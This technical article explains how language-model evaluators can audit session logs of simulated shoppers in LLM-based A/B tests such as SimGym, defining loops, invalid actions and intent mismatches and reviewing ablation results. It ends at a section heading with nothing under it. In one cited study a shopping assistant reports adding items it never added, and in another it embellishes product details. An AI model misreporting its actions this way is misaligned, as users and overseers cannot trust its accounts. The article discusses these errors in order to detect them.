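# Using language models to audit the logs of simulated agent sessions

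## Simulated A/B tests and why their logs are audited

Software companies have begun testing changes to their websites on simulated users before real customers see them. Each simulated user is an agent, a program in which a large language model reads a page, chooses an action such as clicking a link, and reads the resulting page. The agents do not always behave as customers would. Some click the same broken button until their time runs out, and others stray from the purchase they were meant to make. Some researchers therefore have a second language model audit the session logs and identify the sessions that went wrong. The quality of this audit matters because faulty sessions can change the outcome of the test.

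An ordinary A/B test is a randomized experiment on the users of a product. A shop testing whether a new layout sells more shows the current version (the control) to a random part of its visitors and the new one (the treatment) to the rest, then compares how the two groups behave. Each version is an arm of the test. A common measure is the add-to-cart rate, the share of sessions in which a product goes into the cart. If that rate is 8% in the control arm and 9% in the treatment arm, the estimated effect of the new layout is one percentage point. Because the shop assigns visitors at random, the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in the version they saw. But small effects take many visitors to detect, often several weeks' worth, and a bad layout loses sales in the meantime. Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online stores, points out in an engineering post that small merchants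 often lack the traffic to get a clear answer at all.

A simulated A/B test compares two versions of a store using agents instead of human visitors. The experimenter gives each agent a persona (a description of how a certain kind of customer shops) and an intent (what to look for, and whether to buy), and sends agents to both versions. One run of one agent, from the first page it opens until it stops, is a simulated session. The result is again the difference in add-to-cart rate between the arms. Some simulations don't involve browsing. For example, *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska and Mansour, 2026) predicts test outcomes by asking agents with personas structured questions. Browsing is closer to what a shopper does, but a session of a dozen steps can go wrong at any of them.

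### SimGym's agents

*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing system of this kind that Shopify built for its merchants. Its personas come from each shop's clickstream, the record of what past visitors viewed, searched for and bought. The pipeline groups those visits into five clusters and derives each cluster's popular product categories and traits such as price sensitivity and exploration depth, which is roughly how long a buyer looks around before deciding. An intent consists of one sentence naming a product category and another stating whether the agent is ready to buy or only researching options.

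The mix of intents follows real behavior. If a cluster has a mean add-to-cart rate of *a* and the experimenter deploys *n* agents for it, about *a* × *n* of them receive an intent to buy and the rest an intent to browse, with at least one of each. Much of the overall simulated add-to-cart rate therefore comes from the prompts, and the experimenter can learn about a theme (Shopify's word for a store's design and layout) only from the difference between the arms. Mikhail Parakhin, Shopify's chief technology officer, made a related point in the Latent Space interview *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, saying that without historical data, agents just follow their prompts.

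In the February 2026 version, the agents receive an accessibility tree of the page instead of images. The tree is an outline of the page's headings, buttons and links in which every clickable element has an identifier. At each step, the system assembles a prompt from the shopping goal, the persona, the current page, some rules about carts and checkout, and a memory of everything the agent has done so far. The model returns its reasoning, a decision to stop or continue, and the next action. The browser carries out the action, and the system adds the reasoning and the outcome to the memory. Sessions averaged just under twelve steps.

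Castelo and colleagues call this memory a complete session log. More generally, a session log is a step-by-step record of what the agent saw, reasoned and did, and what each action returned. Other papers call it a trajectory, trace or transcript.

A session ends when the agent reaches its goal, hits a limit on steps or time, or triggers a guardrail, a rule that intervenes during the session. One guardrail detects when the agent keeps repeating the same action and stops the loop. Others retry failed calls to the model or pass browser errors back to the agent so it can try something else.

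SimGym runs 600 agents per shop. To choose that number, Castelo and colleagues ran two simulations with identical settings, drew samples of 50 to 700 agents from them a thousand times, and checked how often the two agreed. With 50 agents, the two simulations showed a shift in the same direction in about 51% of shops, which is about what chance would produce. With 700, they did so in about 73%. Agreement improved little beyond 500 agents, and the extra agents allow for sessions that fail. A larger sample reduces random noise, but it cannot remove a fault caused by one of the themes, because that fault recurs in the same arm however many agents visit.

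### Scoring the simulation against real shoppers

Castelo and colleagues checked the simulated differences against the behavior of human shoppers. They took 20 shops in 12 countries that had switched themes and measured the human add-to-cart rate before and after each switch. Because these were not randomized tests, a sale or a change of season could also have changed the rate. The team therefore excluded shops affected by such factors and checked the filtering with a statistical method for estimating causal effects from observational data.

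They then used two main measures of agreement. The alignment rate is the share of shops where the simulated and human add-to-cart rates move in the same direction. It ignores the size of the shifts, so a simulated rise of 0.1 points matches a human rise of 3 points. The Pearson correlation takes size into account. It is the covariance of the simulated and human shifts divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1, with high values when large human shifts go together with large simulated ones. Scaling all the simulated shifts by the same factor doesn't change it, so agents whose shifts were all half as large as the human ones could still score 1.

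Averaged over two runs, SimGym reached an alignment rate of 69% and a correlation of 0.64, slightly below the 0.7 that Parakhin told Latent Space was Shopify's internal goal. With only 20 shops, an alignment rate of 69% is about 14 shops, and flipping a fair coin would do at least that well roughly 6% of the time.

A successor study with the same short title, *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It used 50 shops with real A/B tests and gave the agents screenshots as well as the page outline. It reports 77% alignment (95% confidence interval 66% to 87%) and a correlation of 0.55 (interval 0.32 to 0.72). The agents' shifts therefore appear to carry some information about human behavior, although the strength of the relationship remains uncertain.

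Neither measure shows why a match occurred. Suppose a new theme opens with a pop-up window that people close without thinking but that traps many agents, so the agents' add-to-cart rate falls. If human shoppers also bought less under the new theme, because its product photographs were poor, the shop counts as a success for the simulation even though the trapped agents never reached the photographs. Agent failures can also hide a real effect. A small number of sessions can cause either error, because the add-to-cart outcome differed between the two themes for only about 10–20% of SimGym's agents, and the whole measured effect comes from that minority.

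### What the SimGym audit consists of

Castelo and colleagues use a language model, which they call an evaluator, to review the simulation logs and keep spurious behavior from inflating the metrics. It flags "agents stuck in loops, out-of-stock attempts, intent mismatches". They then use the flagged sessions to analyze what drives the alignment and correlation figures.

A flag is the evaluator's statement that a session contains a named fault. A loop is an action, or a cycle of actions, that the agent repeats without getting closer to its goal. An invalid action is an attempt to do something the environment does not allow, such as buying an out-of-stock item. An intent mismatch is behavior that contradicts the assigned goal or persona, as when an agent told to look for running shoes fills its cart with candles. Some cases are harder to judge. If an agent told only to research options puts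 a product in its cart, it may have lost track of its instructions, or the new theme may be persuasive, which is the effect the test is supposed to measure.

The three categories may also not cover every error. In August 2026, a merchant complained in a review on Shopify's app listing that several AI shoppers had believed a product variant was out of stock when it could be bought. This is only one anecdote, but it describes the reverse of an out-of-stock attempt. The agent gives up on something it could have bought, which would lower the add-to-cart rate.

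Castelo and colleagues do not give the evaluator's prompt, name the model behind it or specify which parts of the log it receives. They do not report how many sessions it flagged, overall or in each arm, and they mention no comparison of its flags with human labels. They do report how many agents became stuck in loops in an experiment on memory, but they do not attribute that count to the evaluator. They also do not explain whether, after someone had examined a flagged session, they counted it in the add-to-cart rate, excluded it or reran it. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the 69% and the 0.64 depend on faulty sessions, or whether the audit changed either number.

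Castelo and colleagues posted the paper on 1 February 2026 with a note that it was not final and that revisions would add more analysis. In the successor paper, Li and colleagues describe no language-model review of session logs. They mention a "failure-mode analysis" that found agents stuck in navigation loops, but not how they carried it out.

Both papers describe another evaluator that is easy to mistake for the auditor. While assembling the set of shops, the researchers had a model compare the old and new themes, using screenshots and the underlying page structure, and grade how large the change was. Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro for this. This evaluator does not judge whether an agent behaved sensibly.

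### Guardrails, audits and validation

An audit also differs from the guardrails inside the agent and from validation against human outcomes, and none of the three can replace the others.

A guardrail acts during a session and catches only the behavior its rule covers. SimGym's loop protection looks for repeated identical actions, so an agent that alternates between two collection pages might go undetected and continue to the step limit. Stopping a session also doesn't remove it from the data. Unless the analyst excludes it, a session that ended at the step limit counts toward the add-to-cart rate just like one in which a shopper looked around and decided not to buy.

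The audit begins once the logs are complete. It can cover the whole session, including the agent's stated reasoning for each action, so it can detect a slow cycle or a forgotten goal that no simple rule describes. It cannot establish whether the agents' preferences match people's. Agents may favor a different theme than people would, even when their logs contain no loops, invalid actions or intent mismatches.

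Validation compares simulated effects with human ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) found that raw language-model outputs recovered only 39% of the human treatment effect in an archive of experiments from the media site Upworthy. Calibrating the outputs against human outcomes closed the gap. Reviewing logs could not have supplied that correction, because it required human data.

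In everyday use, however, merchants cannot validate a simulated test against human results, because they run it before those results exist. According to Shopify's *SimGym* help page, the theme with the higher add-to-cart rate wins the comparison, and merchants can open the recordings and action logs of individual AI shoppers to see what they did. Few merchants will open many logs, since reading 600 of them at five minutes each would take a person 50 hours. Shopify puts the system's capacity at 400,000 sessions a day.

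Failure rates can also change with the system's configuration. When Shopify lowered the model's reasoning effort to save time, error rates rose from 0.5–0.75% to between 4.5% and 10.9%. Shopify does not define "error", and the figure may not include loops or mismatches. Even so, a low failure rate under one configuration is a poor guide to the rate under the next, which is a good reason for an automated audit that can run every time.

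### Recall, precision and specificity

An automated audit is useful only if its flags are accurate, and accuracy has several parts. Suppose people have read all 600 logs of a simulation and found 60 faulty sessions, meaning sessions that contain a fault, whether or not the evaluator noticed it. These counts and those below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sessions | 48 | 12 | 60 |
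| Sound sessions | 27 | 513 | 540 |
| Total | 75 | 525 | 600 |

Recall is the share of faulty sessions that the evaluator flags, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are faulty, here 48 of 75, or 64%. Specificity is the share of sound sessions that the evaluator leaves unflagged, here 513 of 540, or 95%. Overall agreement with the human readers is 93.5%, but this figure is much less informative because an evaluator that never flagged anything would score 90%.

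Precision also depends on how common faults are. If only 15 of the 600 sessions were faulty, an evaluator with the same recall and specificity would flag 12 of them and about 29 sound sessions, so its precision would fall to roughly 29%. An evaluator that performs well on a failure-prone agent can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a reliable one.

In a procedure like SimGym's, someone who examines the flagged sessions can count how many are really faulty and so estimate the evaluator's precision. Estimating recall also requires human labels on a sample of unflagged logs, because the 12 missed sessions in the table are among the 525 that nobody opens.

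## How an evaluator decides that a session is faulty

Counting missed faults and false alarms requires an agreed definition of each fault. Castelo and colleagues do not define the three faults that SimGym's evaluator flags, but other studies of agents describe enough of the process to reconstruct a workable procedure. The audit's designer chooses what material the evaluator receives, asks it one question about each fault, and requires it to cite the step numbers that support each answer and to reply in a fixed format.

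Each fault calls for different evidence. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' errors by whether an action conflicts with the task instructions, the session history, or what the agent can observe of its environment. An intent mismatch conflicts with the instructions, and a loop conflicts with the history. An invalid action conflicts with the environment, but sometimes with a part that the agent cannot observe, as in the case of sold-out products.

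### What the evaluator receives

An evaluator needs the intent and persona assigned to the agent, because it cannot detect a departure from instructions it was not given. It also needs each action, its result, and the page before and after. Without the pages, three clicks on "Next page" look the same whether each one loaded new products or did nothing. The agent's stated reasoning can show why it acted, for instance that it reopened a product to compare prices, but that reasoning is weak evidence of what happened in the store.

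*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) examines how much the choice of evidence matters. In its simulated shop of 10,000 products, one language model plays a customer and another acts as a shopping assistant that searches the catalog and fills the cart. It evaluates the assistant, whereas an audit like SimGym's examines the simulated customer, but the problem of evidence is the same.

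One analysis covers ten questions about a finished session, such as whether the assistant added unwanted products or misstated the stock, and identifies which records would settle each one. A reader who has only the transcript, including all tool calls and their results, has to infer the answers to nine of the ten. Fixed rules can settle four of the questions and help answer two more if the reader also has the customer's intended cart, the full catalog and the reason the session ended. The analysis does not measure how often a model that read only the transcript would guess wrong.

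The evaluator should also use the same evidence for every question. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta for evaluating agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. All its judges draw on one versioned store of facts, so that two judges don't disagree about a conversation just because they were given different price lists.

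### Separate questions and a structured record

Luo and Gao give each kind of error its own judge, which returns a yes or a no with its reasoning. A separate layer of explicit rules combines the answers into a verdict on the whole conversation. Operators can therefore change what counts as a failed conversation without rewriting the judges, and can more easily trace a wrong verdict to the answer or rule that caused it.

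Luo and Gao have to reverse the answers from some of their judges before computing error rates, because those judges answer yes when a conversation is sound ("no hallucination"). An audit can avoid this step by phrasing every question so that yes means a fault, as in "Does the session contain a loop?"

Asking the questions separately costs more, because the evaluator rereads the log for each one. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde used separate judge calls for eight aspects of their shopping sessions, and the median costs add up to about $60 for a run of 160 sessions. Three questions about a SimGym log would probably cost less per session, but SimGym runs 600 agents per shop.

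Zhang and colleagues require their judge to respond only with a score and a short reason in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For an audit, the record should also contain step numbers. A person checking the flag can then open the cited steps instead of the whole log, and a program can confirm that those steps exist and contain the action in question. An invented record for one question might look like this:

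```
{"fault": "invalid_action",
 "answer": "yes",
 "steps": [9],
 "evidence": "asked for the blue shoe; stock record shows 0 pairs"}
```

### Loops

The simplest rule flags a session when the agent performs the same action *k* times in a row, so that *a*ₜ = *a*ₜ₊₁ = … = *a*ₜ₊ₖ₋₁ for some *t*, where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*. With *k* = 2, the rule would flag any agent that scrolls down twice in a row, but with a large *k*, an agent can waste much of its session before the rule flags it.

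Zhang and colleagues chose three repetitions because, they say, that already exceeds the usual bounds of human trial and error, but they cite no measurements of human browsing. Other developers allow more. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding-agent platform OpenHands treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row.

Zhang and colleagues used the rule to collect test cases for *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites that includes a shop, and used a string-matching script to search the logs for repeated actions. They then checked by hand that the agent, rather than a malfunction of the site, had caused each repetition. An audit of an A/B test also needs this check because a loop can be information about the theme being tested. If the new theme has a broken button, human shoppers will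 get stuck on it too.

In one case, an agent looking for an order from April 19, 2023 clicks element 1492 three times, although the page contains no such element. The agent says it is clicking first to go to page 2 of the order history, then to return to page 1, then to go to page 2 again. An evaluator who read only this reasoning would think the agent was paging back and forth, but comparing the actions shows that it is stuck in a loop, repeating the same click.

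The team froze such sessions at the third and sixth repetition and asked a range of models for the next action. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave 2 points for acknowledging the repetition and trying something else, 1 point for changing course without acknowledging it, and 0 for repeating the action. Across all the benchmark's settings, o4-mini agreed with human labels on about 76% of a sample of 160. Excluding two models with incomplete results, the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, scored 0 in between 23% and 59% of cases. The score measures whether an agent recovers, not whether the session is faulty, because a session frozen at the third repetition already contains a loop whatever the agent does next.

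#### What the simple rule misses

An agent that keeps moving from page A to B to C and back to A never performs the same action twice in a row. *TIDE* (2026) detects such cycles by comparing states instead of actions. Its algorithm computes a short code for the state at each step. When a code recurs, the steps in between form a possible cycle. The algorithm counts them as a loop only if an identical cycle came directly before, so it detects a loop when the agent completes the same circuit a second time.

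*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial is a loop, even if other actions come in between. In its experiments with a puzzle called the Lockbox, higher loop rates went with lower success rates (correlation −0.69). The definition would work less well in a shop if the log recorded only the type of each action, because searching, opening a result and going back for each of two products would count as a loop, even though it is an ordinary way to look at them.

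Repeated searches are harder to detect when the agent rewords them. An agent may search for "running shoes", then "cheap running shoes", then "budget jogging shoes", and receive the same products each time. The text of the actions differs, and so does the text of the pages if they display the search term. A programmer could write a rule that compares only the lists of products, but would need a new rule for each other way that repeated actions can look different.

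A language model can compare the meaning of steps instead. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a step loop as two adjacent stretches of *k* steps each, where the second repeats the first in meaning with no observable progress. The judge compares the purpose, action, reasoning and result of the steps at corresponding positions, then answers yes or no. This definition covers both the A-B-C cycle and the reworded searches.

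#### What the simple rule wrongly catches

Three clicks on "Next page" satisfy the rule for *k* = 3, although paging through a catalog is normal shopping. Chen and colleagues avoid this false alarm by comparing results as well as actions. They count step *t* as a repeat if its action *a*ₜ and result *o*ₜ both match those of any one earlier step, so a click that brings up new products isn't a repeat. In a related test, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde count a tool call as redundant only if nothing in the shop has changed since the previous identical call. Viewing the cart again is redundant if it still holds the same products, but reasonable if the assistant has just added one.

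Both definitions can misjudge sessions in an online shop. A customer comparing two pairs of shoes may open the first, then the second, then the first again. The third step repeats an earlier action and returns an identical page, so it counts as a repeat even though people compare products this way. On a live site, a real repeat can also be missed because a countdown timer or rotating banner makes two visits to the same page look different. The designer has to decide which parts of the page to compare.

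Chen and colleagues label a run as looping after a single repeat. Across six models working on tool-use puzzles with a shortened memory, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. A loop is therefore a warning sign, but about two-fifths of looping runs still completed their task.

They also tested a blocker that refused exact duplicates and returned the earlier result. The agent still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. An agent like SimGym's has its own protection against repeated actions, so if the log omits blocked attempts, an evaluator may find no trace of the loop.

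A model that judges meaning also has trouble with legitimate repetition, because it has to decide what counts as progress. Castelo and colleagues print the log of an agent that preferred premium goods and was shopping for a collectible figure. It opened one collection after another, rejected figures priced at $4 to $7, and chose a dragon at $33.18. Each step had the same purpose and, until the last, the same unsatisfactory result. But each collection was new, so the agent was learning what the store sold. The question given to the evaluator should state that new information about products counts as progress.

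#### Combining rules and models

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) combines the two methods in a system that helps small models operate a computer. At each step, a rule compares the proposed action with recent ones, allowing for small differences in where the agent clicks. If the rule finds a repetition, the model checks whether the agent is stuck. Lee and Choi chose this order because rules alone can mistake legitimate repetition for a loop, and small models often misjudge their own progress.

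Running the rule before the model suits a guardrail, which has to run at every step with little compute. In an audit, this order has a serious limitation because the model can dismiss the rule's false alarms but never examines a loop that the rule missed. If an audit needs high recall, the model should read every log, including those in which the rules find nothing.

### Invalid actions

An evaluator can identify some invalid actions from the log alone. If an agent clicks an element that is missing from the page outline it received, as with element 1492, a program can detect the error by comparing the click with the outline. The log is also enough when the page labels a product "Sold out" and the agent tries to add it anyway.

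Other attempts leave ambiguous logs. For example, a theme might keep the "Add to cart" button active for a sold-out color. The agent clicks, the browser reports that the click succeeded, and the cart stays empty. A slow page, a broken button or a missing choice of size could produce the same log. It is just as hard to detect when an agent wrongly concludes that a product is unavailable and leaves, because the evaluator can't tell from the agent's reasoning whether the conclusion was true. The evaluator needs the product's stock record, and in a live store that record must be from the same moment.

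The stock record shows whether the action was invalid, but an agent that could not have known the color was sold out did nothing unreasonable. A customer would probably have clicked as well. Recording whether the page showed the product as unavailable is therefore useful when comparing themes, since a theme that hides this would frustrate people too.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde use a model to judge only the claims that fixed checks cannot verify. Their verifier first replays the successful tool calls in order and reconstructs the contents of the cart after every change. A language model then extracts each concrete claim from the assistant's messages and sorts it into one of three types. The verifier uses fixed checks to compare claims about actions with the tool log, and claims about prices, stock and cart totals with the catalog and the reconstructed cart. The third type, claims about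 a product's attributes, goes to a judge model, which reads the catalog entry and labels each claim as supported, embellished, contradicted or without any basis.

In one session, a customer asked for a trucker cap and a wool beanie, and the assistant replied that it had added both, but the tool log contained no call to add them before the reply. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde call this a phantom action, and its rate ranged from 5% to 16% across the eight assistants they tested. In another session, the assistant described licorice twists as slightly crunchy when the catalog called them chewy. An evaluator could catch this error only by reading the catalog entry, because the customer chose a different product and ended up with exactly the intended cart.

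The approach would also work for simulated shoppers, with some changes. SimGym's agents click on pages instead of calling tools, so an auditor would have to reconstruct the cart from the cart page or the shop's records. Prices and stock never change in the simulated shop, which makes the checks easier than in a live store.

The judge's answers to the questions left to it are also uncertain, since Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde did not compare them with human labels. When they had a second model rescore 300 sessions, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.92 on whether tool calls were correct, a measure that relies partly on exact matching, but at only 0.49 on whether the assistant had asked for clarification at the right times.

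### Intent mismatches

"Intent mismatch" covers several faults. Luo and Gao's criteria for simulated customers who chat with a business's agent are a useful starting point. Intent consistency requires the simulated customer to express every assigned intent and introduce no new ones. Persona consistency requires its questions, tone and behavior to fit the assigned character. Its messages must also be comprehensible and must not reveal the simulator's instructions. Repeated runs with an unchanged agent should preserve the task and give similar results.

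Luo and Gao rank intent above persona, because a convincing simulated customer that changes the task without notice can make the agent under test look better or worse than it is. They require audited evidence on these criteria before releasing a simulator, but their published studies evaluate the judges and do not report how often simulated customers met the criteria.

Stability is a property of repeated runs, so no evaluator can assess it from one log. Comprehensibility matters less for agents that browse, though an agent might, for example, paste its instructions into the store's search box. The criteria for intent and persona apply directly, and they help to separate four kinds of mismatch. Take an agent whose assigned intent is to look for running shoes and buy a pair:

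- It contradicts the goal if it finds a suitable pair at a suitable price and leaves because it is "only browsing".
- It invents a goal if it buys the shoes and then starts looking for candles.
- It omits the goal if it reads the home page, declares its task complete and never looks for shoes. An agent that searched properly and found nothing suitable has not omitted anything.
- It breaches its persona if it is supposed to be price-conscious but picks the most expensive pair without looking at the others.

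An agent that is asked to buy shoes but buys only candles has both omitted a goal and invented one. The evaluator can cite a particular step as evidence of a contradiction or an invention, but an omission has no such step, so the evaluator has to name what is missing from the whole session. The evaluator usually needs the whole session to judge a persona breach too, because a single purchase seldom contradicts a general tendency such as price sensitivity.

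*Diagnosing with Insights* defines another fault, action mismatch, in which an action does not fit the agent's preceding reasoning. If an agent decides to open the running shoes but clicks on candles, it probably chose the wrong element by accident. The agent may correct the slip at the next step, so an evaluator should compare the agent's behavior with the assigned intent before reporting an intent mismatch.

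#### When the agent changes its mind

A justified change of mind is the hardest case to tell from a fault. For example, an agent told only to research options may add a product to its cart for the same reasons a person would, such as clear photographs and a generous returns policy.

Luo and Gao can forbid the customer from forming new intents because they are testing the agent that answers the customer, so the customer should stay the same. A test of two themes measures the customer's response. If an analyst applied the same ban to changes in willingness to buy and excluded the flagged sessions, they would discard every session in which the new theme persuaded a browsing agent to buy. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde avoid this problem by fixing the intended cart before the conversation starts, but they acknowledge that their method cannot represent shoppers whose preferences change during the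 conversation.

An evaluator can handle such cases in two steps. It first decides whether the agent departed from its assigned intent, then whether a page the agent had already seen gave a shopper with that persona a reason to do so. If the agent departed without such a reason, the session contains a mismatch. If it had a reason, the session is doubtful and a person should review it. *MIRAGE-Bench* has a similar middle category. Zhang and colleagues give 1 point to an agent that leaves a loop without mentioning it, because they cannot tell whether it noticed the problem or escaped by chance.

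To judge a change justified, the evaluator should cite evidence from the page and give the step number. The agent's explanation is not enough, because language models readily produce plausible reasons for what they do. For example, the agent that clicked element 1492 gave a plausible reason every time.

### A worked example

The following ten-step log is invented. The agent's intent is "You are looking for running shoes. You are researching options." Its persona is price-conscious, with moderate exploration depth.

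| Step | Stated reason | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find running shoes | Search "running shoes" | Six shoes, $80 to $120 |
| 2 | Look for lower prices | Search "cheap running shoes" | Same six shoes |
| 3 | Try another term | Search "budget jogging shoes" | Same six shoes |
| 4 | Try a broader term | Search "affordable trainers" | Same six shoes |
| 5 | See more results | Click "Next page" | Six new shoes |
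| 6 | See more results | Click "Next page" | Six new shoes |
| 7 | See more results | Click "Next page" | Six new shoes, one reduced from $65 to $39 |
| 8 | Check the reduced shoe | Open its product page | Blue and gray on offer; free returns for 60 days |
| 9 | At this price, with free returns, there is no need to keep looking | Click "Add blue to cart" | Click completed; cart empty |
| 10 | Blue did not work, so try gray | Click "Add gray to cart" | Click completed; one item in cart |

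The shop's stock record, which is not part of the log, shows no blue pairs and 14 gray ones at the time of the session. The rules in this example flag three identical actions in a row and any action that returns an error. The model reads the log and the assigned intent. The combined check uses the rules, the model and the stock record, and splits the question about intent as described above. The outputs are also invented.

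| Part of the log | Rules | Model | Combined check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, steps 1–4 | No flag; the search terms differ | Loop | Loop |
| Paging, steps 5–7 | Loop | No flag; every page is new | No flag |
| Blue shoe, step 9 | No flag; no error returned | Possible invalid action | Invalid action; no blue pairs in stock |
| Decision to buy, steps 8–10 | No rule applies | Intent mismatch | Doubtful; for human review |

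The rules produce one incorrect flag. The model identifies the reworded searches but cannot determine why the cart was still empty at step 9, which the stock record explains. The model also labels the purchase a mismatch because the agent was only supposed to research options. The combined check accounts for the large discount and free returns the agent saw before deciding, which could well persuade a price-conscious shopper to buy.

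The order of the checks matters here because if the model had reviewed only what the rules flagged, as in *CANDID*, it would have examined steps 5 to 7, dismissed the false alarm and passed the session as sound.

The session is faulty by the definition used so far, because it contains a loop and an invalid action. But the agent recovered from both, and neither explains why a shoe ended up in its cart. Only the doubtful change of intent could explain that. A single yes or no for the whole session would hide this difference, so the evaluator should record a separate answer for each fault, with its step numbers.

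## Simulation experiments on faulty sessions

A loop that lasts until the step limit can prevent a purchase, but one that the agent soon escapes may not change the add-to-cart rate. SimGym provides the most direct evidence of how much such faults affect the results of a whole simulation. In ablation experiments, Castelo and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the system at a time and measured how well the simulated shifts in add-to-cart rate still agreed with the human ones. Some of the changes made the agents fail far more often.

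### Agents without memory

In the memory ablation, the agents received only the current page and their persona at each step, with no record of what they had already seen or tried. Across the same 20 shops, the correlation with human shifts fell from 0.64 to 0.29, and the alignment rate fell from 69% to 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

The sessions themselves also went worse. The share of agents that reached their goal fell from 90% to 45%, and the share that ran into the step limit rose from 9.59% to 54.93%. Castelo and colleagues then sorted a subset of the agents by what had happened to them:

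| Behavior | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Product not found | 36.36% | 11.11% |
| Reached products but added none | 40.27% | 26.67% |
| Failed to add | 5.28% | 1.04% |
| Stuck in a loop | 8.50% | 45.70% |
| Rejected the price | 0.88% | 0.89% |
| Theme exit | 8.70% | 14.59% |

The table covers only agents whose add-to-cart outcome differed between the two themes, about 10–20% of the 1,200 agents the paper reports per method. The paper does not explain how that number relates to 600 agents in each of 20 shops, so readers cannot convert the percentages to counts. An agent that got stuck on both themes before adding anything to the cart is therefore missing from the table, although its sessions still counted toward both add-to-cart rates.

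The 8.50% is therefore the share of agents that got stuck in loops among those that produced the measured effect, not SimGym's overall loop rate. This makes it more worrying than a general failure rate of the same size. Another 5.28% fell under "failed to add", which Castelo and colleagues do not define and which may include out-of-stock attempts. They also do not report how many of the stuck agents were in the control and treatment arms, so it is unclear whether the loops pushed the results in one direction or mostly canceled out.

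Li and colleagues repeated the ablation in their 50-shop study of May 2026. Without memory, alignment fell from 77% to 42% (95% confidence interval 30% to 54%) and the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.00 (interval −0.28 to 0.28). This is much stronger evidence than the February result, in which the drop in alignment amounted to about three shops. The May result covers only one group of shoppers, called skimmers, who accounted for 64.5% of the sessions in which the visitor did not leave immediately.

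Li and colleagues report that 70.7% of "diverged" agents without memory got stuck in navigation loops. They don't define "diverged", but it probably again means agents whose outcome differed between the themes. They also don't give the share for agents with memory, so the May paper doesn't compare loops before and after memory was added.

### Noise or inflation

In the February ablation, agreement with human shoppers was lower when agents looped more often, and the May results fit the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that the loops acted as noise. Suppose that agents who don't get stuck add a product to the cart in 10% of sessions under either theme, but that 5% of control sessions and 25% of treatment sessions end in a loop before the agent adds anything. The simulated add-to-cart rates are then 9.5% and 7.5%, and the two-point drop reflects only how often each theme traps an agent.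 If the themes that trap agents are not the ones that put people off, shifts like this are unrelated to the human shifts and weaken both measures of agreement.

Removing memory also prevented the agent from comparing a shoe with one it saw three pages earlier, so its decisions would probably have become less informative even if it had never got stuck in a loop. The ablation cannot separate this effect from that of the loops. A comparison of models in the May paper has a similar limitation. With text-only agents, replacing Google's Gemini 3 Flash with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS lowered alignment from 70% to 59%, but the paper does not report whether GPT-OSS got stuck more often or made choices less like a human's.

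The ablations also don't rule out that faults inflate agreement by happening to move the agents in the same direction as people, which is the concern that led Castelo and colleagues to introduce their audit. The researchers could test this simply by recomputing the alignment rate and the correlation without the flagged sessions, but neither paper reports such a calculation. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that an agent design that produces many loops predicts human behavior badly. Nobody has shown how much of SimGym's reported agreement depends on the faults that remain.

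### Agents with other personas

Castelo and colleagues also varied the personas, while still telling every agent what to look for. In one version the agents had no persona, and in another they had generic personas, which the team built from the pooled data of ten busy shops similar in industry, region, price and catalog size. The table combines these results with those of the memory ablation. The averages cover two runs of each version, but the number of matching shops and the slope come from the better run, which the paper plots.

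| | SimGym | Generic personas | No personas | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alignment rate | 69% | 62% | 52% | 55% |
| Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Shops with matching direction, plotted run | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Slope, plotted run | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agents that reached their goal | 90% | 90% | 79% | 45% |
| Agents that hit the step limit | 9.59% | 9.22% | 17.03% | 54.93% |

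The slope describes the line of best fit for simulated shifts against human shifts. Each additional percentage point of human change corresponded to about 0.57 points of simulated change with SimGym's own personas, but only 0.18 points with generic personas.

These results are a useful check on the alignment rate as a metric. Both versions matched the human direction in 15 shops, even though one captured the size of the shifts much better. If every match were a coin flip, the probability of at least 15 matches in 20 shops would be

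P(X ≥ 15) = (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1%,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 matches. Since the plots show the better of two runs, the fairer figure is the chance that at least one of two guessing runs does so well, which is about 4%.

The generic personas averaged 62%, so their other run must have matched in only about 10 shops. This means an unchanged system can gain or lose about five matches between runs. Removing faulty sessions might change the size of many shifts without changing the alignment rate, and an apparent change in the alignment rate might be due to chance. Anyone measuring the effect of an audit should therefore also look at the slope and the correlation.

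The agents with generic personas also show that a low failure rate does not guarantee humanlike behavior. They reached their goals as often as SimGym's standard agents and hit the step limit slightly less often, but their correlation with human shifts was less than half as high. Castelo and colleagues suggest that these agents were looking for products the shop's real customers did not want. Among the agents whose outcome differed between themes, 43.56% of those with generic personas found no suitable product, compared with 36.36% in the standard version. An audit for loops and invalid actions would have found little wrong with these sessions.

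#### Can navigation failures produce agreement?

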